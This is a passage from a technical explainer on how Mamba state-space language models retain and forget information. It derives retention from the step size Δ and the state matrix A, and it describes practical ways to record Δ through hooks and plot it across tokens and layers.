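# Reading memory and forgetting from the step size and hidden state of Mamba models

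## What a selective state-space block stores and how it updates

Mamba, introduced by Gu and Dao in *Mamba* (2023), is a neural-network architecture for processing sequences, mostly text. Like other state-space models, it carries information forward in a hidden state, a fixed-size array of numbers that it updates once for each new piece of input. Most large language models are instead transformers, whose attention layers directly access every earlier position in the text.

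While a transformer generates text, it stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token (a word or a fragment of one) in every attention layer. *Mambalaya* (2026), a paper on running Mamba efficiently, calls this key-value cache an "uncompressed record of every token ever seen" and the Mamba state a "compressed summary". If a name appeared on page one, the transformer's cache has an entry for it, whether or not attention uses that entry. A Mamba layer has no separate entry for the name. It adds information from every token to the same array, and each later token shrinks the old contents and adds something new, so it's not obvious how much of the name remains.

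Because the state has a fixed size, memory use stays constant however long the text is, but information gets lost. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) studied this in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, using a lookup task in which the model reads a list of key-value pairs and must then return the value for a given key. They show that reliable recall requires the model's width multiplied by its state size to grow in proportion to the number of pairs. They also tested pretrained Mamba-2 models of 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters on lists of random pairs, and accuracy fell as the lists got longer.

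A language model turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back. In a Mamba model, each layer is one Mamba block. Only two parts of the block, a short convolution and the state-space recurrence, move information between positions.

### One token through a block

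The released model with 370 million parameters is a convenient example because Danielle and Paulo's commented walkthrough of its code, on the forum LessWrong, lists the size of every array. The model's residual stream is 1,024 numbers wide.

The block first normalises the token's vector and multiplies it by two learned matrices, each of which produces 2,048 numbers. One set goes into the memory path, and the other becomes the output gate at the end. Each of the 2,048 positions in the memory path is a channel with its own small state.

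The short convolution then replaces the current value in each channel with a weighted sum of that value and the three before it, using four learned weights and a bias per channel. The result passes through a smooth nonlinearity called SiLU, which multiplies a number by its own sigmoid, to give x_t, the input to the recurrence at position t. The phrase "the current token" is slightly loose from here on, because x_t already mixes four neighbouring positions and, in any layer above the lowest, the residual stream has also brought in context from further back. A deep layer therefore writes a processed vector into its state, and that vector may have little to do with the word printed at that position.

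From x_t the block computes the three quantities that make Mamba "selective":

- The write map B_t has 16 numbers and sets where in the state the input goes.
- The read map C_t, also 16 numbers, sets which parts of the state come out.
- The step size Δ_t has 2,048 numbers, one per channel. It scales both the decay of the old state and the writing of the new input.

B_t and C_t are linear projections of x_t. To compute Δ_t, the block projects x_t down to 64 numbers and back up to 2,048, adds a learned bias, and applies the softplus function, log(1 + e^z), which makes every value positive. Each channel's step size therefore depends on all the channels of x_t, not just its own. Gu and Dao first used a bottleneck only one number wide, reasoning that a token that should be ignored should be ignored in every channel. They later widened it, which lets channels differ and adds few parameters.

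Each of the layer's 2,048 channels holds 16 numbers, called modes, so the layer's state contains 2,048 × 16 = 32,768 numbers. To update the state, the block multiplies each number by a factor between 0 and 1, then adds the new input, scaled by the step size and the write map. Each channel's output is the dot product of its 16 modes with C_t, plus a fixed multiple of x_t.

Finally, the output gate multiplies each channel's result by the SiLU of the numbers set aside earlier, and a last matrix reduces the 2,048 channels to 1,024 for the residual stream. The gate acts after the readout, so it does not change the state. When the gate is near zero for a token, almost none of that channel's memory reaches the rest of the model at that position, but the memory remains intact and can still contribute to the output at a later token.

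### The recurrence and its symbols

In compact form the update and the readout are

```
h_t = Ā_t h_(t-1) + B̄_t x_t
y_t = C_t h_t + D x_t
```

where h_t is the hidden state after token t and y_t is the output before the gate. For a single mode n in a single channel c of the 2023 design, this becomes

```
h(t,c,n) = exp(Δ(t,c) · A(c,n)) · h(t-1,c,n) + Δ(t,c) · B(t,n) · x(t,c)
y(t,c)   = sum over n of C(t,n) · h(t,c,n) + D(c) · x(t,c)
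```

The state matrix A is diagonal, so it can be stored as a list of numbers, and its modes don't mix inside the recurrence. Training learns the logarithm of −A, which keeps each diagonal entry of A negative. Since Δ is positive, each diagonal entry of Ā = exp(ΔA) lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying Ā over successive tokens gives the fraction of an earlier write that remains in each mode.

A and D are constant after training, while Δ, B and C change with every token. The discretised state matrix, Ā, combines the fixed A with the changing Δ. As Bhattacharya (2026) explains in *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models*, the decay therefore varies with the token even though A does not. Inspecting A alone shows how fast a mode decays per unit of step size, but not what step sizes a given text will produce. Gu and Dao considered making A depend on the input as well. They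 left it constant because A affects the model only through its product with Δ, and they expected a varying A to perform about the same.

The D term carries x_t directly to the output, bypassing the state, and the convolution gives the layer access to the previous three positions even if the state is empty. A strong output from a channel therefore doesn't prove that the channel's state retained anything.

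A simple recall task shows what the write map B and the read map C do. Koren and colleagues removed the decay, gate and nonlinearities from a one-layer Mamba, so that each update only added the product of x_t and B_t to the state. Suppose the text is "A 6 B 3 C 7 B" and the correct next token is 3. The convolution places each token next to its predecessor, so when the model reaches 3, x_t contains both B and 3. The write map uses the key B from this pair as an address, and the pair is added to the state at that address. When B recurs, the read map computes the same address from the current token. The dot product then returns the stored 3, with a little interference from the other pairs because their addresses are only approximately distinct. Koren and colleagues found this mechanism in models they had trained on the task. It shows that an address in the state is a direction across the modes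 rather than a slot reserved for one key.

Readers who check the code against the original paper will find one mismatch. Continuous-time theory supplies the formula for Ā, and the paper gives a matching formula for the write factor:

```
B̄ = (ΔA)^(-1) · (exp(ΔA) − 1) · ΔB
```

The released code uses the shortcut B̄ = ΔB, which, as Danielle and Paulo explain, agrees with the full formula when ΔA is small. At ΔA = −0.1 the shortcut writes about 5 percent more than the full formula, and at ΔA = −2 it writes more than twice as much. The mismatch also affects a well-known interpretation of Δ. Gu and Dao use the full formula to prove that with one mode, A = −1 and B = 1, the recurrence becomes the classical gate of older recurrent networks, h_t = (1 − g) h_(t−1) + g x_t, where g is a sigmoid of the input. This gate replaces a fraction g of the old state with the same fraction of the new input.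 Under the shortcut the decay factor is still 1 − g, but the write factor is Δ, which has no upper limit, so the gate is a good intuition for Δ but a poor basis for exact calculations.

### From fixed dynamics to selective ones

State-space models before Mamba, of which S4 is the best known, used the same recurrence but kept Δ, A, B and C constant, so every token decayed the state by the same amount and entered it in the same way. Training was fast because a recurrence with constant coefficients is equivalent to one long convolution, which a computer can evaluate over the whole text at once. Gu and Dao tested the effect of constant coefficients with selective copying, a task in which the model must reproduce certain tokens scattered at random among filler. A plain S4 model got 18.3 percent right, and the same model with input-dependent Δ, B and C got 97.0 percent. Inside the full Mamba block,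 which adds a gate and a short convolution, S4 got 56.4 percent and the input-dependent version got 99.8 percent, so gating alone did not make up the difference. The long convolution can't be used when the coefficients vary, so Gu and Dao replaced it with a parallel scan, which computes the recurrence in chunks. Their implementation keeps the state in the processor's fast on-chip memory and writes only the outputs to main memory, so a researcher who wants h_t at every position usually has to recompute it.

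### Mamba-1 and Mamba-2

*Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) introduced Mamba-2, and the 2023 design has since been called Mamba-1. Both use the same recurrence but differ in how much of the state shares a decay rate.

In Mamba-1, each channel has its own Δ, and each mode within the channel has its own entry in A. Gu and Dao initialize these entries to −1, −2, …, −16 by default, so one step size produces sixteen different decays. A moderately large Δ can nearly erase a channel's fast modes while preserving much of the content of its slow ones.

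Mamba-2 groups channels into heads, typically of 64 or 128 channels. Each head has a single number for A and a single Δ per token, so everything in a head decays by the same factor. Dao and Gu accept that this may slightly reduce what the layer can express, but it turns most of the computation into matrix multiplication, which modern processors do very efficiently. As a result, the layer runs 2 to 8 times faster and can use a much larger state.

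The array sizes in two models show how much the designs differ. The Mamba-2 example is an 8-billion-parameter Nvidia model that Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) trained for *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*. The sizes are for one layer and one token.

| Quantity | Varies with the token | Mamba-1, 370M | Mamba-2, Nvidia 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| State matrix A | no | 2,048 × 16 | 128 |
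| Step size Δ | yes | 2,048 | 128 |
| Decay factors Ā | yes | 2,048 × 16 | 128 |
| Write map B | yes | 16 | 8 × 128 |
| Read map C | yes | 16 | 8 × 128 |
| Hidden state h | yes | 2,048 × 16 = 32,768 | 128 × 64 × 128 = 1,048,576 |

The Nvidia layer has 128 heads of 64 channels, with 128 modes per channel. The heads are divided into eight groups of 16, and the heads in each group share the same B and C. The layer's state is 32 times the size of the smaller model's, but it has only 128 decay factors per token, compared with 32,768 for the Mamba-1 layer. This makes Mamba-2 much easier to plot, but the plot is coarser because each factor applies to all 8,192 numbers in a head, so they decay at the same rate. If one fact written to a head survives and another vanishes, the difference must come from B, C or what later tokens wrote over them.

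Mamba-2 also changed the order of operations. Mamba-1 computes Δ, B and C from x_t, after the convolution. Mamba-2 computes them from the block's input, in the same step that produces the channels. In the released code, B and C then go through the convolution with the channels, but Δ does not. Within the layer, a Mamba-1 step size therefore depends on the current position and the three before it, while a Mamba-2 step size depends only on the residual stream at the current position. Mamba-2 also adds a normalisation just before the final projection. Its successor, Mamba-3, drops the short convolution and normalises B and C, according to the blog post *Mamba-3 Part 1*.

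Mamba-1 can also have a large state. Waleffe and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Mamba-1 with 128 modes per channel, but they left it out of their longer training run because it ran almost three times slower than its Mamba-2 counterpart.

### The models that researchers have examined

Most of what anyone knows about memory in these networks comes from a handful of models with public weights.

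| Model | Design | Layers | Residual width | Channels | Modes per channel | State numbers per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba 130M | Mamba-1 | 24 | 768 | 1,536 | 16 | 24,576 |
| Mamba 370M | Mamba-1 | 48 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 16 | 32,768 |
| Mamba 790M | Mamba-1 | 48 | 1,536 | 3,072 | 16 | 49,152 |
| Mamba 1.4B | Mamba-1 | 48 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 16 | 65,536 |
| Mamba 2.8B | Mamba-1 | 64 | 2,560 | 5,120 | 16 | 81,920 |
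| Falcon-Mamba 7B | Mamba-1 | 64 | 4,096 | 8,192 | 16 | 131,072 |
| Nvidia Mamba-2 8B | Mamba-2 | 56 | 4,096 | 8,192 (128 heads) | 128 | 1,048,576 |
| Codestral-Mamba 7.3B | Mamba-2 | 64 | 4,096 | 8,192 (128 heads) | 128 | 1,048,576 |

Gu and Dao trained the five smallest models on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection, in sequences of 2,048 tokens. These models take little compute to run, and studies often use the smallest, the 130M model, as *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (2026) does. Bhattacharya measured all five, along with Falcon-Mamba and two small Mamba-2 models.

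In *Falcon Mamba*, Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues (2024) report training the Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon-Mamba model on 5.8 trillion tokens, with text lengths rising from 2,048 to 8,192. They added normalisation layers after B, C and Δ because the loss tended to jump suddenly during training. A script that recomputes the step size from the standard Mamba-1 formula will get wrong values on this model unless it includes these layers.

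*Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) uses the two large Mamba-2 models to study why Mamba models fail to retrieve facts from long texts. Nvidia's is a base model, trained only to continue text, on sequences of 4,096 tokens. Codestral-Mamba, which Mistral AI released as *Codestral Mamba* (2024), has nearly the same dimensions but was trained further to follow instructions and write code. It was consistently more accurate at retrieval, and Yarden and colleagues had to use phone books of 400 entries to expose its weaknesses, compared with 150 for the Nvidia model. Two models can thus differ a good deal in what they retain even when their states have identical shapes in each layer.

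In Nvidia's study, Waleffe and colleagues also trained a transformer of about the same size on the same data, which allows a direct comparison with attention. The transformer has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, and every head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each per token, so its cache grows by 262,144 numbers with each token. The Mamba-2 model's state has about 58.7 million numbers across its 56 layers, as many as the transformer's cache holds after 224 tokens. At 4,096 tokens, the length on which both models trained, the cache is about 18 times larger than the state.

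## Calculating retention from the step size and the state matrix

The step size Δ and the state matrix A determine exactly how fast old information decays in the hidden state, and the calculation uses only sums and exponentials.

### From the continuous equation to one token's decay

State-space models start from an equation in continuous time. For a single mode with a negative decay rate A, a write map entry B and an input x, the equation is

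```
dh/ds = A h(s) + B x(s)
```

where s is a notional time inside the model. Without input, the mode shrinks at a rate proportional to its own size, so after a duration Δ it has fallen to exp(ΔA) times its starting value. Each token supplies its own Δ, and exp(ΔA) is therefore the fraction of the mode that survives that token, which is Ā. *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* takes the time reading literally and treats Δ as the processing time of a word.

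The exponential exp(ΔA) is always positive. The cruder approximation 1 + ΔA would take less compute, but with A = −1 and Δ = 2 it equals −1, which would flip the sign of everything in memory.

To include the input, multiply both sides of the equation by exp(−As) and integrate over the token's duration, holding B and x constant:

```
h_t = exp(ΔA) h_(t-1) + [integral from 0 to Δ of exp(A(Δ − s)) ds] · B x_t
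    = exp(ΔA) h_(t-1) + (1 − exp(−|A|Δ)) / |A| · B x_t
```

Engineers call this rule a zero-order hold. The textbook derivation assumes constant Δ and A, and Mamba applied the formula to a changing Δ without proof. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li et al., 2026) gives a proof. It integrates A over each token's interval, holding A at its end-of-interval value, and recovers exp(ΔA) with the current token's Δ and A. Since A is constant in Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, the decay factor is exact in both.

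### Retention over a stretch of text

Substituting the update into itself, token after token, turns the state into a sum of old writes, each multiplied by every decay factor that came after it. A product of exponentials is the exponential of a sum, so

```
retention from j to t = Ā_(j+1) · Ā_(j+2) · … · Ā_t
                      = exp( A · (Δ_(j+1) + Δ_(j+2) + … + Δ_t) )
```

Forgetting depends on the accumulated step size, and the distance t − j has no separate effect. A mode decays by the same factor over a hundred tokens with Δ = 0.001 as over one token with Δ = 0.1.

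Suppose a model writes a name into its state and then reads 100 filler tokens, each with Δ = 0.005. The accumulated step size is 0.5, so a mode with A = −1 keeps exp(−0.5) = 0.607 of the name, while a mode with A = −16 keeps exp(−8) = 0.0003. If the next token has Δ = 2, which equals the total for 400 filler tokens, the sum rises to 2.5 and the share kept by the A = −1 mode falls to exp(−2.5) = 0.082.

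When Δ is roughly constant, a half-life is easier to picture than a sum. Setting exp(−|A|Δn) to one half gives

```
half-life     = ln 2 / (|A| Δ)          tokens
time constant = 1 / (|A| × mean Δ)      tokens
```

The time constant is the number of tokens after which 37 percent of a mode's initial value remains. For the filler in the example, it is 200 tokens in the slow mode and 12.5 in the fast one. Gu and Dao set the bias of the step size so that, before the input's contribution is added, Δ starts training between 0.001 and 0.1. Combined with their starting values for A, this range gives time constants of very different lengths.

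| Δ at every token | Half-life, A = −1 | Half-life, A = −16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 693 tokens | 43 tokens |
| 0.005 | 139 tokens | 8.7 tokens |
| 0.1 | 6.9 tokens | 0.4 tokens |

Half-lives of this kind mislead when Δ is uneven, as in the example, where the last token alone removed 86 percent of what was left. The retention formula is still exact in that case, and so is the time constant if the mean of Δ is taken over exactly the tokens in question. Averaging the decay factors instead gives a wrong answer. Over the example's 101 tokens, the mean of Ā is 0.9865, and 0.9865^101 is 0.253, three times the true retention.

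Two mistakes are easy to make in code. The first is starting the sum of Δ at the written token instead of the one after it. A token's own Δ decays the earlier state but not the token's own contribution, so this mistake understates retention, especially for tokens with a large Δ. With A = −1 and Δ = 2, it does so by a factor of seven. The second mistake is calculating retention by dividing one running product of Ā by another. These products become too small for single-precision arithmetic, after about 1,300 filler tokens in the A = −16 mode, and the division then returns meaningless values. Keeping a running sum of Δ, subtracting its values at the two positions, and exponentiating A times the difference avoids this problem.

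A Mamba-1 layer needs only one running sum of Δ per channel to calculate retention, because all 16 modes in a channel share the same Δ. If the A = −1 mode retains a fraction r, the A = −16 mode retains r to the sixteenth power, for any text. A channel therefore can't erase its slow mode while keeping its fast one. Huang, Sarabia and colleagues (*Understanding Input Selectivity in Mamba*, 2025) tried a variant in which Δ differs between modes instead of between channels. In their test task, the model had to return whatever followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, so it had to discard an outdated pairing and keep the others. The variant matched or beat standard Mamba at every model size they trained.

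### The step size as a gate, and the update in released models

Gu and Dao need only a few lines to prove their Theorem 1, the equivalence with the classical gate. Let a channel have one mode, with A = −1 and B = 1, and let z be the linear function of the input that goes into the softplus, so that Δ = log(1 + e^z). Write σ for the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Then

```
decay:  exp(−Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^z) = 1 − σ(z)
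write:  (1 − exp(−Δ)) / 1       = σ(z)
```

and with g = σ(z) the update is h_t = (1 − g) h_(t−1) + g x_t. The softplus makes this work, since its exponential cancels the logarithm. Gu and Dao give the connection as their reason for choosing that function.

Under this rule, the new state lies between the old state and the new input. A large Δ replaces the old state with the input, while a Δ near zero keeps the old state and ignores the input. Much of the informal discussion of Mamba, and some of the theory, relies on this picture. *A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics* (Shandirasegaran, Zhang et al., 2026) analyses a one-layer model that keeps 1 − σ of the state and writes with σ. The model's gate weights start at zero, which makes σ one half, so every token halves the state at the beginning of training. The amount of training the model needs therefore involves powers of one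 half, with the distance between related tokens in the exponent. Those rates don't apply to a released Mamba, whose slowest modes start with half-lives of up to several hundred tokens.

Lahoti and colleagues show that replacing the factor exp(A(Δ − s)) in the integral above with its value at the end of the interval, which is 1, gives the shortcut ΔB used in the released code. They call this rule exponential-Euler, and *TIDES* (2026), a paper on how these models represent time, uses the same name when describing Mamba's implementation. Under the exact rule, the early part of a token's input decays while the rest is still arriving, and the simplified rule omits this decay.

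With A = −1 and Δ = 2, the exact write factor is 0.865 and the released one is 2. Both rules multiply the old state by 0.135, so the retention and write factors add up to 2.135 in the released update and 1 in the gate. Modes that decay faster diverge from the gate at much smaller step sizes. With A = −16, the released write factor is already twice the exact one at Δ = 0.1.

The difference between the exact and released writing rules doesn't affect retention, which depends only on decay, but it does affect how large the state can get. *Sessa* (Horbatko, 2026) proves that under exact writing a mode cannot exceed the largest value of B·x divided by |A|, because each update averages the old state with the new input. Under the released rule, the input in that average is multiplied by |A|Δ/(1 − exp(−|A|Δ)), which is 2.3 in the example and grows without limit as Δ increases.

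Mamba-3 needs a modified calculation. Lahoti and colleagues let A vary with the token, so the exponent becomes the sum of each token's product ΔA. They found that a varying A performed about the same as a constant one, as Gu and Dao had guessed, and kept the varying A for consistency. Their model also writes each token twice, on arrival and again at the next step, with weights that depend on the step sizes of both tokens. A learned rotation turns pairs of modes as the text goes on. Rotation doesn't change the length of a pair, so the decay formula still gives how much of a write remains, but the write's direction in the state keeps changing.

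### When forgetting is exponential in distance

If Δ is constant, as in S4, the accumulated step size is Δ times the distance, and retention falls exponentially with distance. Horbatko proves the same exponential decay for any stable linear system with constant coefficients. In Mamba, Δ varies, so the accumulated step size can grow at any pace and retention need not fall exponentially with distance.

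Horbatko bounds how much a small change to an earlier token can alter a block's output. The bound is a constant times exp(−λ × accumulated Δ), where λ is the decay rate of the slowest mode. To express the bound in terms of distance, he assumes that the mean step size stays above some positive number c over every relevant stretch, a condition he calls "failed freeze time". Retention over n tokens is then at most exp(−λcn). With λ = 1 and c = 0.01, retention is at most 37 percent after 100 tokens and less than 0.005 percent after 1,000. He assumes the condition so that he can compare Mamba with his own architecture in a regime that is hard for both, and he does not measure how often trained models meet it.

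A model avoids the condition by keeping Δ near zero for as long as the memory must last. At Δ = 0, the decay factor is 1 and the write factor is 0, so the state does not change. Softplus never outputs exactly zero, but its output can be very small. With a softplus input of −10, Δ is 0.000045, and a mode with A = −1 retains 91 percent of its contents after 2,048 such tokens.

Huang and colleagues reach the same exponent by differentiating the state with respect to an earlier input. Their derivation separates how changing a token affects what it writes from how the change affects its Δ, and therefore how much of the older state it erases. Both effects then shrink by the same retention factor. They show that if the accumulated |A|Δ stays below some number c however long the text runs, at least a fraction e^(−c) of the sensitivity to the token's own write survives. They note that the argument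 also holds for Mamba-2.

They also tested whether models learn this solution in training. The task was to read a random sequence and reproduce its fifth token at the end, using a small model with the convolution and gate removed. On sequences of 50 tokens, the selective layer scored 100 percent when each input included its position and 8 percent when it did not. A model with constant coefficients failed either way. In models that had learned such tasks, most decay factors were close to 0 before the token to be remembered and close to 1 from that token onwards, so the state was erased and then frozen. Δ is computed from the layer's current input, so without positions or some other cue in that input, the layer has no basis for freezing the state at the right token. In a deep language model, lower layers might provide that cue.

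Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, argue that a token's influence still decays exponentially with distance in models with selection. They prove that its influence at distance n is at most a constant times A_max^n, where A_max is the largest decay factor of any mode at any token. A model can nearly freeze its state for many tokens, but not forever, because normalisation bounds a block's inputs and the softplus of a bounded number has a positive minimum. For texts of ordinary length, the bound can be too loose to be useful. If a single token has Ā = 0.9999, A_max is at least that high for the whole text, and the bound allows 90 percent of the constant to remain after 1,000 tokens. The accumulated sum is far more informative because it uses each token's actual Δ.

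They also measured influence in Mamba models of several sizes. Its logarithm fell in a roughly straight line with distance, both before and during training, which is consistent with exponential forgetting. They then trained image classifiers that read a picture as 1,024 pixels and answer at the end. Adding noise to the last 32 pixels cut Mamba's accuracy from 67 to 13 percent, while noise in the first 32 cut it only to 66. A transformer lost more accuracy from noise at the start. The accuracy of H3, an older state-space design covered by the same theorem, fell only from 65 to 57 percent when the last pixels were corrupted, so decay alone can't explain the size of Mamba's loss. One possible reason is that noisy pixels can produce large step sizes and erase the memory of earlier pixels, which is the second effect in the analysis by Huang and colleagues.

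If Δ shrank in proportion to 1/t as the text went on, the accumulated sum would grow logarithmically and retention would follow a power of j/t. This is between freezing and exponential decay, since a power of j/t falls much more slowly than an exponential. Wang and colleagues point out that HiPPO, the theory behind the initial values of A in S4 and Mamba, originally included a 1/t factor and weighted the whole past equally. The later models dropped the factor, so their weighting decays exponentially for older input.

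### What a long memory costs

Small Δ preserves the state, but keeping every decay factor near 1 can make positions hard to tell apart. Let A_min be the smallest decay factor over a text of T tokens. Wang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the largest difference between any two states in the text is at most 1 − A_min^(T−1) times the largest difference between the inputs written to the state. When nothing decays, each state is nearly the same as the one before, so later layers have little information to tell positions apart. Wang and colleagues call this over-smoothing.

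The bound is restrictive only in extreme cases. Over 2,048 tokens, A_min = 0.999 gives a factor of 0.87, and A_min = 0.99999 gives 0.02. A single resetting token brings A_min close to zero and makes the bound trivial. The theorem also assumes that the decay factor and Δ sum to at most 1, which does not hold in the released code. A mode with A = −1 violates this assumption at every token, because exp(−Δ) is always larger than 1 − Δ. Rescaling each write by Δ/(1 − Ā) makes the argument valid again, but the bound then applies to the rescaled inputs.

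The empirical evidence is stronger. In every block of a 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba, the states at different positions were more alike than the inputs written to them. When Wang and colleagues trained models of different depths on texts of 2,048 tokens, those with more than 48 layers did worse than those with 16, although extra depth helped up to a point when the texts were longer. They attribute the decline to over-smoothing, but very deep networks can be hard to train for other reasons.

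A layer could avoid both problems if some of its modes kept nearly everything and others almost nothing. In more than 60 percent of channels in the trained models they examined, the decay factors differed by less than 0.5. They therefore fixed one mode's decay factor at 1 and another's at 0, and trained small models to look up values in lists of key-value pairs. With 256 pairs, an ordinary four-layer model recalled 34 percent and the modified one 82 percent. In a two-layer model, fixing only the mode with a decay factor of 1 raised recall from 36 to 56 percent.

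That permanent mode differs from a frozen one, in which Δ is held near zero and both decay and writing stop. Setting A to zero fixes the decay factor at 1, which stops only the decay. The model continues to add new writes to the state, so an item with a retention of 1 may still be hard to recover from the sum.

### Why Δ and the state have no fixed scale

The last case shows that Δ alone is a poor measure of memory. Decay depends only on the product ΔA, so a channel with A = −1 and Δ = 0.1 and a channel with A = −0.1 and Δ = 1 both keep 90.5 percent of their state per token, even though their Δ values differ tenfold. The usual reading of a large Δ as a reset also depends on A. With A = −0.01, a token with Δ = 2 keeps 98 percent of the old state while writing the new input at full strength.

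Multiplying Δ by any positive number k and dividing both A and B by k leaves the decay and the write factor unchanged, under both the exact rule and the one in the released code. A trained network can't make this exchange perfectly, because k times a softplus is not in general another softplus. It comes very close when Δ is small, because softplus(z) is then almost e^z and adding ln k to the bias multiplies Δ by almost exactly k. Training can therefore settle on quite different step sizes for channels that forget at the same rate. Averages of Δ over a layer's channels, such as those in *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times*, may predict how long people look at a word, but they don't give the layer's rate of forgetting. Calculating that rate requires multiplying each channel's Δ by its A before averaging.

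The size of the state is just as arbitrary. Multiplying a mode's entry in B by 1,000 and dividing its entry in C by 1,000 makes the mode's values 1,000 times larger but leaves the output unchanged. In Mamba-1, this change can be made directly to the weights, because B and C are plain linear projections. In Mamba-2, a nonlinearity follows those projections, so changing the weights no longer has exactly this effect, but the recurrence itself can still be rescaled in the same way. Larger values therefore don't make a mode a stronger memory, and ranking modes by size mostly ranks the arbitrary scales that training produced. Retention is what remains of a write relative to its original size, so the arbitrary factor cancels.

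Individual modes are also ambiguous in Mamba-2. All the modes in a head decay at the same rate, so mixing them with any invertible matrix, with B mixed the same way and C mixed to compensate, leaves the output unchanged. The recurrence therefore gives no reason to examine mode 5 of a head rather than some other linear combination of the head's modes. In Mamba-1, the values of A differ within a channel, which rules out such mixing, so each mode can at least be identified by its decay rate.

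## Recording and plotting the step size across tokens and layers

Calculating retention requires the Δ that a model computed for every token, channel and layer, but the fastest Mamba implementations don't return these values.

### Getting Δ out of the model

The usual way to record a value inside a neural network is a hook, a function that the software calls whenever a chosen part of the network runs. Fast Mamba code bypasses many hooks because it does most of the block's work in a fused kernel, a program that runs several steps on the graphics processor without returning the intermediate results. In the code library lrnnx, for example, a hook on the step-size projection never fires on the fast path, because that path passes the projection's weights and bias to the kernel as plain arrays, and the kernel adds the bias and applies the softplus. According to a comment in the code, this path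 also "Doesn't support outputting the states".

A hook that doesn't fire causes no error, so a script can work on one machine and record nothing on another. Hugging Face's *modeling mamba* uses the fast kernels when they are installed. Otherwise it warns that the fast path is unavailable and falls back to a slower implementation, which is the one a researcher recording Δ wants.

*Mamba Lens*, by the developer Phylliida, provides a version of Mamba-1 with a named hook at every step. `hook_delta_2` records the output of the step-size projection, including its bias, before the softplus. `hook_delta` records Δ itself, and further hooks record Ā and the hidden state after each token. The option `fast_ssm=True` switches to the official kernel and disables the hooks for Δ, Ā and the state, but `hook_delta_2` still works, and applying the softplus to its output recovers Δ. The headings in the documentation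 give both step-size hooks a width of 64 on the 370M model, but the code produces 2,048 numbers, one per channel.

Recording Δ in Mamba-2 takes an extra step, because the raw step size becomes Δ only after adding the head's bias and applying the softplus. The documentation page TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.ssm2_mixer module* describes a tool that reads the raw step size from the block's input projection and fetches the bias and A separately. According to the same page, the tool gets B and C from the convolution hook, which fires only while the model processes its prompt and not while it generates. Feeding the generated text back in as a prompt makes the hook fire for that text too.

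If no hook is available, a researcher can capture each block's input and recompute everything from the layer's weights. Bhattacharya did this, then reconstructed the block's output and compared it with the reference code's output. The relative error was at most 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ on the Mamba-1 models and 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ on Mamba-2. This check is worth copying because omitting a bias or normalisation layer produces plausible but wrong step sizes.

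Saving Δ is enough, because Ā can be computed from Δ and A in one line of code and would take 16 times as much space. On the 370M model, Δ comes to 98,304 numbers per token across the 48 layers, or about 400 megabytes for 1,000 tokens in single precision.

### Before or after the softplus

Δ is the value after the softplus, and only Δ enters the decay, but Yarden and colleagues used the value before the softplus for one of their plots. In each layer of their two Mamba-2 models, they averaged this value over the digits of the phone number the model had to retrieve, then subtracted the average over the digits of all the other numbers in the phone book. They found that averaging after the softplus "introduces artifacts", which they attributed to the softplus being nonlinear. Their other experiments, including those that patched Δ, gave equivalent results with either value.

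Two imaginary heads show how far the averages can diverge. Between one token and another, the first head's gate opens slightly and the second head's closes slightly:

| | Before the softplus | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | −8 → −6 | 0.0003 → 0.0025 |
| Head 2 | 3 → 2.9 | 3.05 → 2.95 |
| Mean | −2.5 → −1.55 | 1.52 → 1.48 |

The mean before the softplus rises, but the mean of Δ falls. If both heads have A = −1, head 2 loses about 95 percent of its state at each token in either case, so it has almost no memory. In head 1, retention over 100 such tokens drops from 97 to 78 percent. The mean of Δ does not show this change because head 2 dominates the mean.

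The mean before the softplus reflects the change here, but it gives a move from −12 to −10 the same weight as any other move of that size, even though that move would matter only over tens of thousands of tokens. It also can't be converted into retention, since the softplus of −2.5 is 0.08, far from the Δ of either head. The mean is therefore a poor measure of how much a layer forgets, though it is a reasonable measure of how strongly the layer's gates respond to one kind of token compared with another.

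### Drawing the heat map

The usual plot is a grid with a row for each layer and a column for each token, coloured by the mean of Δ over the layer's channels. Since Δ has no fixed scale, one row with large values can make variation in the others hard to see. Scaling each row by its average makes tokens comparable within a layer. Comparing layers requires |A|Δ, and in Mamba-1 the natural choice for A is the value for the slowest of a channel's 16 modes, because that mode limits how long the channel can retain information.

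The mean over channels is a bigger problem because it can hide the slow channels. Suppose that 2,000 of a layer's 2,048 channels have Δ = 0.5 at every token and the other 48 have Δ = 0.0005, with A = −1 throughout. The mean is 0.488, which corresponds to a time constant of about two tokens, but the time constant of the 48 slow channels is 2,000 tokens. If Δ in those 48 channels rises to 0.05, they lose almost everything they hold within 100 tokens. The layer has then lost its long memory, but the mean has risen by only a quarter of one percent, which is too small to see on a colour scale.

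Calculating retention in each channel before averaging reveals the loss. In this example, average retention over 100 tokens falls from 2.2 percent to 0.02 percent. Plotting a low percentile of Δ alongside the mean also reveals it, if the percentile is low enough to fall among the slow channels, which here make up only 2.3 percent of the layer.

*Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* gives each word a single Δ, the largest among its tokens. For retention, the sum is correct, because a word split into three tokens with Δ = 0.1 each multiplies the state by exp(−0.3|A|), not exp(−0.1|A|). The maximum also tends to be larger for words with more tokens, because there are more values to choose from.

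The token labelled under a column may not be the one that raised Δ there, because the convolution in Mamba-1 lets a full stop raise Δ at the first word of the next sentence.

### Sentence starts and human reading times

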